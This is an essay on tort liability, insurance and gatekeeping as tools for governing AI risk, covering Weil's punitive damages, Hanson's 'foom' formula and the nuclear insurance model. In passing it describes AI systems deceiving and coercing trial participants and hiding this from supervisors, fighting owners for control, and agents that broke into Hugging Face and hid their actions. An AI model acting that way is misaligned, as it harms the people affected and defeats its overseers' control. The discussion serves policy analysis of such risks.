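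Court fines against lawyers are a partial test of whether liability makes users more careful. Since 2023 American courts have fined lawyers who filed documents containing citations that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers were easy to identify, could pay, and had a professional duty to check, yet invented citations kept appearing. The fines were mostly a few thousand dollars, so larger ones might have worked better. The cases also concern only whether people check an AI's work, so they don't test whether liability affects which kind of AI people buy.

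OpenAI's conduct is a further reason for doubt. It was the user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, understood them better than any customer could, and had plenty of money to lose, yet it let more than a thousand of them run with safeguards off. It may have had little reason to fear liability, because the law on such incidents was unclear and the likely damages were small next to its revenue. A clear rule with large penalties might have changed its decision, but so might a duty on developers to isolate their tests properly.

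## Harms too large to be paid for or insured

OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage from the break-in at Hugging Face, but no AI company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. At $10 million a life, the value American regulators use, the deaths alone would come to $10 trillion.

Suppose a developer and its insurers can together pay $10 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the safeguard saves the developer only $5 million in expected damages, so it has little financial reason to take care. Users and most deployers would have even less reason, because they have less to lose.

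### Insurable, uninsurable and final

In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure of about $10 million per death. For harm below that level, the law can require a developer to buy insurance, and victims can expect to be paid.

When a harm exceeds what a company can pay or insure, courts can still award damages, but the award would bankrupt the company and leave most victims with little. This limit isn't fixed. Weil used $1 trillion in his law review article, but he would have courts start with a low figure and raise it for any company that proves it can buy more insurance. Making several companies jointly liable wouldn't raise the limit much. Weil estimates, in a discussion of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating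 AI Risk*, that it would rise less than tenfold.

Some disasters would leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue or be sued. The prospect of paying damages therefore can't deter a developer from causing such disasters, although its staff have other reasons to avoid them.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system had goals its makers never intended, and the makers were lucky to discover this through a drug trial rather than a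 catastrophe.

The participants would receive their $10 million in ordinary damages. The court would then add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same system might have caused. In its simplest form, the calculation is

extra damages = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of a payable harm

Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. It also has a one in a thousand chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The extra damages after that accident would be 1,000 times the expected harm, or $100 billion. The developer would pay them for only one in every thousand such models on average, which comes to $100 million per model released.

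Weil's own formula, in his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the bill among the victims:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of EP over all payable injuries. EP is 1 if a precaution that halves the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if the precaution cuts that risk by only 10%.

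The last fraction is meant to stop a developer from eliminating only the warnings. A company could train its system never to lie to trial participants without making it safer in other ways. Under the formula, the company would still owe large damages for other accidents that reveal the same danger.

Weil isn't consistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm but then suggests that juries could measure the harm the system actually did, which removes the division. In his clinical trial example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe leads to $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. That is the right amount only if an accident like the one in the trial was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award should have been $20 billion.

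### Whether the remedy could work

A jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have done before the release. Each side would call experts, who might use tests of the model's abilities and its tendency to deceive. If one expert put the risk at one in a million and another at one in a hundred million, the award would differ a hundredfold depending on which one the jury believed.

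Weil replies that juries' errors matter little as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award. This is true only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and the other half award $19 billion. A developer that can pay no more than $10 billion then expects to pay $5.5 billion, so it takes too little care.

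The developer's ability to pay also depends on how often catastrophic risks produce smaller accidents. The table uses the same $100 trillion catastrophe and a developer that can pay $10 billion.

| Chance of a payable accident | Accidents per catastrophe | Extra damages owed | Share the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $10 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 billion | 10% |
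| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $10 trillion | 0.1% |

A company the size of Alphabet could pay much more than $10 billion, but not $10 trillion. At $10 million a life, the extinction of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one in a million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, and the developer would owe at least that much even if a smaller accident were certain to come first. Weil accepts that the remedy is unlikely to work for the most extreme risks if there are only ten warnings for each catastrophe.

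The Hugging Face break-in revealed dangerous behaviour but did little direct damage, which suggests that some warnings occur. But nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, and the most dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Weil points out that a strong rule could work even if no court ever awarded damages under it, because developers only need to expect such cases, though developers who expect no warnings would ignore the rule.

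American courts would probably refuse to award these punitive damages without new legislation. Courts normally require malice or recklessness rather than mere carelessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it wrote that few awards of ten times the victim's loss or more would be acceptable. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the loss. The best precedent for him is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). The Court upheld an award more than 500 times the loss in that case, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but the defendant had acted in bad faith.

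A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit. Some states, including California, also don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a law requiring developers to insure against these awards would have to lift that ban too. Weil was still promoting punitive damages for uninsurable risks in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards would leave developers very unsure which dangers to reduce. A company might decide it was safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good engineering.

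### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to leave juries less discretion. His post *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. He lists eight features that could contribute to an accident:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
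- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' harm, N is how many of the features contributed, and M and F are numbers that legislators would choose. Liability would be strict, and developers would have to carry insurance.

For example, suppose the Hugging Face break-in caused $1 million in harm, M is also $1 million and F is 3. A jury might find four of the eight features: the agents acted by themselves, could do many tasks, hid what they did, and had negligent supervisors. OpenAI would then owe $2 million × 3⁴, or $162 million. If the jury also found that the agents had stolen property, the total would triple to $486 million. With all eight features, it would be about $13 billion.

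A developer can estimate damages in advance more easily under Hanson's formula than under Weil's proposal, and the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of human extinction. But Weil objects that many of the formula's features aren't yes-or-no questions, and that Hanson gives no good reason to weight them equally. The formula measures how closely an accident resembles one particular disaster, so it would add little to the damages for a chatbot that nearly helped a terrorist start a pandemic.

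Hanson argues that warnings should be common. A foom disaster requires many unusual things to go wrong together, so there should be many more cases where only some of them do. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail. This is plausible for early, clumsy systems and less so for very capable ones. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried about AI than Hanson, wrote that he could see the proposal "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide.

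### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry has faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor could have. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry owes and requires it to buy insurance up to that limit.

Each American nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims, with no guaranteed sum. The $16 billion is a lot for an insurance scheme, but in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion.

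Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would adapt this model to AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, whether or not it was careless, and would have to buy insurance. With only one liable party, insurers don't have to reserve money for claims against the developer, the deployer and the user over the same accident, so they can offer more cover.

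A cap on liability helps developers less than it seems to, because they can't pay more than they have anyway. Trout would set the cap well above what they could pay alone, so that compulsory insurance increases the amount at stake. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion wouldn't make developers any more careful and would only reduce how much AI they build. The largest ordinary policies seem to pay out only a twentieth of that, so the state or a shared industry fund would have to provide most of the cover.

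Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that also helps their rivals, but nuclear insurers pool their money and don't compete much, and they send engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the utility's two top executives had ignored, and both executives were dismissed as a result. Insurance would also help with overconfidence, because the leading AI developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and its premium would depend on the insurer's estimate instead.

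The United States has only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a shared fund would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one. If six companies each promised $10 billion, the fund would have $60 billion. The companies would also have a strong reason to watch one another. But they build their models with similar methods, so a flaw that bankrupted one company might soon appear at the others.

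The nuclear comparison leaves open which party should pay. A power company runs the reactor, and its insurance also covers the firm that designed it, so claims fall on the operator rather than the designer. Applied literally to AI, this rule would make the deployer or user liable. Trout chooses developers because he thinks they can prevent catastrophes at the lowest cost, especially as AI systems become more autonomous. That makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer both designs and operates. If a stranger runs an open-weight model at home, only the developer could have bought insurance, and it would have had to do so before releasing the model. Making only the developer liable also gives a careless deployer less reason to add safeguards.

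Weil opposes the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, so its developer should bear the whole risk. He is right that a cap on liability weakens deterrence if the developer could otherwise pay more. For losses that no developer could pay, Trout's compulsory insurance would deter more than unlimited liability for a debt that nobody can collect.

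### A fee before training

For uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government itself insure developers and charge a fee for each large training run. In the earlier example, the fee would be $100 million, the expected harm. Under Weil's rule, the developer would owe the same amount on average, but through a $100 billion award that it probably couldn't pay. The fee also doesn't depend on a warning accident, or on anyone surviving to go to court. Trout admits that no government could compensate people for an existential disaster, but a fee charged beforehand can still deter developers from risking one.

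To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. It would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, a method designed to make honest answers the most profitable. A developer's answer wouldn't count towards its own fee, because the developer would want to give a low one. Money from the fee could support safety research through quadratic financing, a system Buterin helped to invent, in which the government adds more to projects that attract many contributors.

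Experts who answer honestly can still be badly wrong. If they put the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe at one in 10,000, the fee would be $10 billion, but at one in 100 million it would be $1 million. Weil prefers to wait for an accident because it reveals something about the particular system. He adds that a government able to measure the risk in advance could simply decide whether to allow the release. Trout's fee would also apply only above a threshold of computing power, a kind of rule that Buterin thinks quickly becomes outdated.

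### Compensation without fault

No-fault schemes address another part of the problem, getting money to victims quickly. Haykel describes the industry-funded American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

A similar fund for AI would be much less useful after a catastrophe. The vaccine programme pays $250,000 for a death, so a million deaths would cost $250 billion even at that modest rate. Fund managers also wouldn't know how much to charge developers, since there is little data on harm from AI agents. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might stay out to avoid paying for the others.

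Funds also give companies little reason to be careful. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund reduces this problem by paying victims when the polluter can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund would work well for AI accidents that a developer could eventually pay for, and victims wouldn't have to wait for the developer to pay.

### What insurers cover in 2026

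Insurers have been withdrawing from much smaller AI risks than these. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings based on these forms by the end of July 2026, and that 2,369 were in force. The count comes from an insurance marketplace and covers filings, not policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that it may take some time to learn how widely insurers use the forms.

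The broadest form excludes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job. In the bakery case, the software firm's general liability policy might not cover the explosion, even though $10 million is an ordinary sum for an insurer.

Many other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company sells risk data to insurers, so she has a commercial interest, but the filings also suggest this. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a proper market for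 AI insurance.

Some specialist firms sell AI cover. In 2025, for example, Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty AI. These firms advertise limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which would cover the harm in the bakery example but not the damage from an attack on a power grid.

The largest developers have more insurance, though not enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" from a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies about to sell shares disclose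 even unlikely risks, so the warning isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic also disclosed in its filing that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other people's losses) (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In practice, the biggest developers use investors' money to cover part of their losses.

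In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier developers set up a jointly owned insurer. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool money for research, much as the nuclear industry does. Dattani co-founded an AI insurance company, so he knows the market and could gain from its growth. Rival developers might agree to weak standards, unless each feared having to pay for the others' accidents.

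### Developer liability or rules in advance

When insurers can cover a loss, people's limited ability to pay is a reason to hold developers liable. A large developer can buy more insurance than almost any user, and compulsory cover would ensure that money was available for claims. The present insurance market is a reason to start with modest requirements, because requiring $10 billion of cover immediately might stop development at all but the richest companies.

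The argument for setting rules in advance is stronger for larger catastrophes. A duty to test a model or keep it secure, like those in SB 1047, can prevent harm that nobody could pay for. Weil's main objection is that regulators don't know which precautions would make a model safe. That is a good reason to let developers choose many of their own safety methods, but not to rely on damages they would never have to pay.

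Weil would combine the two approaches. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it had enough insurance or money of its own to cover that harm. Insurers would be more cautious than an overconfident developer, but if the regulator's estimate were $1 trillion, no developer could meet the requirement and the rule would amount to a ban. Someone replying to Hanson on the forum LessWrong suggested requiring cover of $10 billion to $100 billion from the most ambitious laboratories. The richest of them could meet that requirement, but the worst disasters would remain uninsured.

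Weil accepts that governments may need to approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, if smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe turn out to be rare. Buterin's proposed emergency shutdown of AI hardware goes further, and would also require governments to act before the catastrophe.

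## Whether developer liability creates gatekeepers

Buterin fears that developer liability would create gatekeepers as a side effect, whereas requiring government approval for every AI release would do so openly. He offers no evidence for the side effect in *d/acc*, but banks, websites and internet providers are possible comparisons, since all have faced penalties over other people's conduct.

### One thief among ten thousand customers

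Suppose a developer makes $40 in profit a year from each customer and must pay for any harm customers do with its model. If one customer uses the model to steal $1 million, the developer loses a year's profit from 25,000 others.

Companies hire freelance security testers to find flaws in their software, and these testers ask a model for much the same help as thieves do. If one in 10,000 customers who claim to be testers is a thief, the developer expects to pay $100 a year in damages for each one it serves. It could refuse to serve testers or charge them more, though it would first have to find out which customers are testers. It could also check their identities. If a check costs $10 and keeps out nine in ten thieves, expected damages fall to $10 and the developer makes $20 on each tester, so it has a reason to check.

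Now suppose a tester gains $500 a year from the model and would pay $100 to stay anonymous. The tester will accept the check to keep using the model. But the check costs $110 in all, counting the lost privacy, and prevents only $90 of harm. The developer requires the check anyway because it doesn't bear the loss of privacy.

A negligence rule could avoid this if courts weighed the loss of privacy from a precaution as well as its price. If they counted only the $10, they would find a developer negligent for not checking, and the rule would produce the same gatekeeping as strict liability.

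### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

American banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. They must also work out how the customer is likely to use the account, watch for anything unusual, and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. But no rule requires a bank to close an account because it reported a transaction, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

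Many banks have closed accounts because of the risk of breaking money-laundering rules. GAO surveyed 406 financial institutions, 115 of them near the Mexican border, according to CUNA's *MSBs and financial inclusion*. An estimated 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for this reason, though a bank that closed one account counts as much in that figure as one that closed a thousand. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) lists small businesses that handle a lot of cash among the business customers these banks dropped most often. Some of the closed accounts presumably belonged to criminals.

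Lawful business can look criminal to a bank. For example, produce distributors wire money to Mexican farmers, who may immediately withdraw it in cash to pay their workers. A bank can find out that this is innocent, but checking takes time, and a small customer may not be worth the effort. The penalties also encourage over-reporting. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* points out that nobody has faced enforcement for reporting too many transactions.

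The US Treasury calls it "de-risking" when banks drop broad categories of customers instead of judging each one. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* lists the groups most affected: smaller money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments.

The damage can spread to firms that never dealt with the bank that made the decision. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) found that exporters in emerging Europe sold less abroad after stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules led to their local banks losing access to international payment services. A later version under the same title, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed. If an AI supplier dropped a start-up because it considered the start-up's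 field too risky, the start-up's customers might be harmed in the same way.

This is good evidence that penalties can lead companies to exclude harmless people. It is weaker evidence about tort liability, because the law orders banks to check identities, and regulators can punish poor procedures even when nobody has been hurt. Banks also have fewer alternatives to excluding customers, because they can't build safeguards into money itself, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request from anyone.

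### Websites after FOSTA

In 2018 Congress removed part of the legal protection that Section 230 gives websites. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution if they knowingly assisted sex trafficking. Its most serious offence carries up to 25 years in prison.

Craigslist, a classified ads site, closed its American personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill. In a notice quoted in MPR News' *Online crackdown of sex trafficking ads chills untargeted speech* (2018), it explained, "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services." This is very close to the mechanism Buterin describes. Craigslist couldn't easily separate traffickers from people looking for a date, and it lost little revenue by removing everyone because the personals were free to post.

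Reddit banned four communities related to sex within hours of FOSTA's passage, according to Reason's *Hours After FOSTA Passes, Reddit Bans 'Escorts' and 'SugarDaddy' Communities*. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* adds that many companies closed or limited services, including some that had little to do with the law's target.

The companies were reacting to a law that prosecutors and victims hardly used. By March 2021 the Justice Department had brought one case under the new criminal provision, and a court had dismissed the only suit for damages, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021).

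Most of the advertising moved to other sites. On 6 April 2018, two weeks after Craigslist closed its personals, the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex adverts. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 American cities by how heavily people there had used the two sites, since any effect of the closures should have been largest where use was heaviest. It found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or murders of women. Within six months, adverts and visits to the remaining sites had risen by nearly as much as the two closed sites had lost, and about 75% of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

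The move made policing harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and the FBI had much more trouble locating victims and traffickers afterwards. No single site replaced Backpage, so the market became less concentrated. Decentralists usually welcome that, but in this case it also left fewer companies that a court could reach.

OCCRP's *Online sex trafficking market has evolved since 2018, GAO report reveals* points out that researchers can't separate the law's effects from those of the seizure. There is also some evidence that FOSTA helped. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, found that prices for the youngest group of sellers rose by 7–17% relative to others, which suggests that selling minors became harder. The draft also mentions a large review site that blocked American visitors until December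 2019, a regional ban of the kind Buterin fears.

Like Craigslist, an AI developer could drop a legally risky service, such as help with biology or security work, to protect the rest of its business. But FOSTA threatened managers with prison under a new and vaguely worded standard, so companies probably reacted more strongly than they would to ordinary negligence claims.

### The internet provider that kept its customers

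Copyright law produced much weaker gatekeeping. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices about connections used for illegal copying. A 1998 law protects internet providers from liability for such copying if they have a policy of cutting off repeat offenders "in appropriate circumstances", so Cox had a reason to police its customers.

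Cox sent warnings, suspended some connections, and considered ending service only after 13 notices. The music companies pointed out that it cut off 32 subscribers for copying during the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying the notices identified.

A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the sum but still held Cox liable for contributing to the copying. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability too, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way, so knowing that some customers break the law isn't enough. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged the copying or sold a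 service with no substantial lawful use.

Cox probably kept its subscribers because they paid every month, whereas Craigslist's personals brought in no money. Cox also decided to keep them before the verdict, so it may have underestimated what it could owe. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep large business customers and drop individuals and small firms in risky fields.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but criticised the new rule. She wrote that internet providers no longer face any realistic prospect of liability for their customers' copying, and that Cox is now free to abandon its policy. If providers keep sending warnings anyway, something other than liability must be motivating them.

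The ruling should help AI developers in copyright cases over what users do, since general models have many lawful uses. It doesn't protect them from negligence claims over injuries. The Court also observed that internet providers can't directly control how people use their connections, but the developer of a hosted model has far more control over how people use it.

### What AI companies already restrict

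AI companies adopted many restrictions in 2025 and 2026, before any court had made a developer pay for a customer's attack on someone else.

| Company and date | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Government ID for organisations that want some of its most advanced models through its developer platform | A small minority of developers break its rules |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No service for companies with majority owners in China or other unsupported regions | Legal, regulatory and security risks |
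| OpenAI, September 2025 | Plans to estimate users' ages, with ID checks in some cases | Safety of teenagers |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview only for selected organisations | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |

None of these explanations is mainly about paying for customers' misdeeds, though companies have little reason to say they fear lawsuits. The timing suggests that liability influenced the restrictions on teenagers. OpenAI announced its age checks three weeks after the parents in *Raine* sued, and families had already sued Character.AI. Altman acknowledged that ID checks would compromise adults' privacy but called it a worthwhile trade-off. But these suits were about harm to the users themselves, which holding users liable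 can't remedy.

The other restrictions seem to have more to do with security and competition. Identity checks and regional bans also help a company stop rivals from training models on its answers, which it would want under any liability rule.

Companies already restrict their most dangerous capabilities without strong liability, so shielding developers wouldn't end gatekeeping. Liability could still increase it a good deal where companies don't yet check who their users are. Most people can open an ordinary chatbot account without showing a passport, and a developer that owed damages for every scam committed with its chatbot might start requiring one. Liability would add less for the capabilities that companies already restrict. This judgement is based on a handful of announcements, since nobody has compared similar developers under different liability rules.

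### Publishing a model when every copy could bring a lawsuit

Developer liability could affect open-weight models more than hosted ones, because developers of open-weight models can't monitor customers, raise prices or close accounts. Whether they could still publish their models depends on the liability rule.

Suppose a developer gains $5 million in reputation and related business from publishing a model, and the public gains $50 million. Copies of model A do $10 million of harm, but the developer could cut that to $6 million by spending $2 million on extra training before release. Copies of model B do $200 million of harm whatever the developer does.

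| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every copy | Not published | Not published |
| Negligence | Published with the extra training | Not published, if courts judge the release itself |
| Exemption | Published without the extra training | Published |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay $8 million for training and damages to gain $5 million. It therefore keeps model A private, even though the public would gain far more than it lost from the model's release. If the developer is exempt from liability, it releases model A but loses the financial reason to make it safer, and it releases model B as well.

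A negligence rule gives the best results here, but it leaves model A's victims without compensation. Those results also depend on courts asking whether the developer should have published at all, and Weil doubts they would. A small developer that can't predict what a court will consider careful might keep even model A private.

OpenAI has shown what reasonable care could involve. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of its threshold for high risk. A large company can afford such tests, but a university group might need a standard that is cheaper to meet, or a public laboratory to run the tests for it.

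The Future of Life Institute's model bill is limited to foreseeable catastrophes, and the European Union's directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, so neither goes as far as strict liability for every copy. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that open-source communities have often fixed security flaws quickly. Liability that stopped people from publishing models might therefore remove some protection too.

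### Closed leaders and foreign developers

Buterin thought the problem of open models was manageable because the strongest models would probably be closed. Two weeks after he published *d/acc*, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1. But at the end of 2026 the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still closed, as he expected. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

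But a thief only needs a model that is good enough. If open models catch up with closed ones within months, liability for developers of closed models will only delay many kinds of misuse. Buterin might still value that delay, because it would give hospitals time to fix their software.

If strict liability stopped American companies from publishing open models, people could download Chinese ones instead, much as advertisers moved to foreign websites in 2018. The harm might continue, and victims would have fewer defendants with assets in the United States to sue. Courts could still reach American firms that host or adapt the foreign models, which is an argument for keeping some liability on deployers.

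### How user liability can centralise AI

Holding users liable can require gatekeepers too. Before music companies sued Cox, they sued individuals for sharing songs. They usually had only an IP address, so they needed the internet provider's records to find a name. One jury ordered a student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. But copying was so widespread that, in the U.S. Supreme Court's words, pursuing individuals "does little to stem the tide".

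Victims of AI misuse would need similar records, even if credentials hid each user's name until a judge asked for it. Careful users might want records as well. For example, a warehouse manager accused of causing an explosion would want a log of what the assistant did.

User liability would also be harder on small users than on large ones. Suppose legal advice and insurance for using AI cost $5,000 a year. A company with 1,000 staff pays $5 per employee. A freelance translator pays the whole $5,000, and will give up AI if it adds only $3,000 to her income. People with almost nothing to lose may ignore the risk, so the pressure would be greatest on people with a house or some savings but no legal department. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that overburdening developers would similarly favour larger firms.

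Small businesses might respond to strong user liability by buying from a company that promises to protect them. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over what its Copilot assistants produced, and to pay any damages, provided the customers used the product's built-in filters. A volunteer who publishes a model can't credibly promise that. This could push cautious small businesses away from open models and towards the biggest closed providers, which would protect them only if they left the provider's controls switched on.
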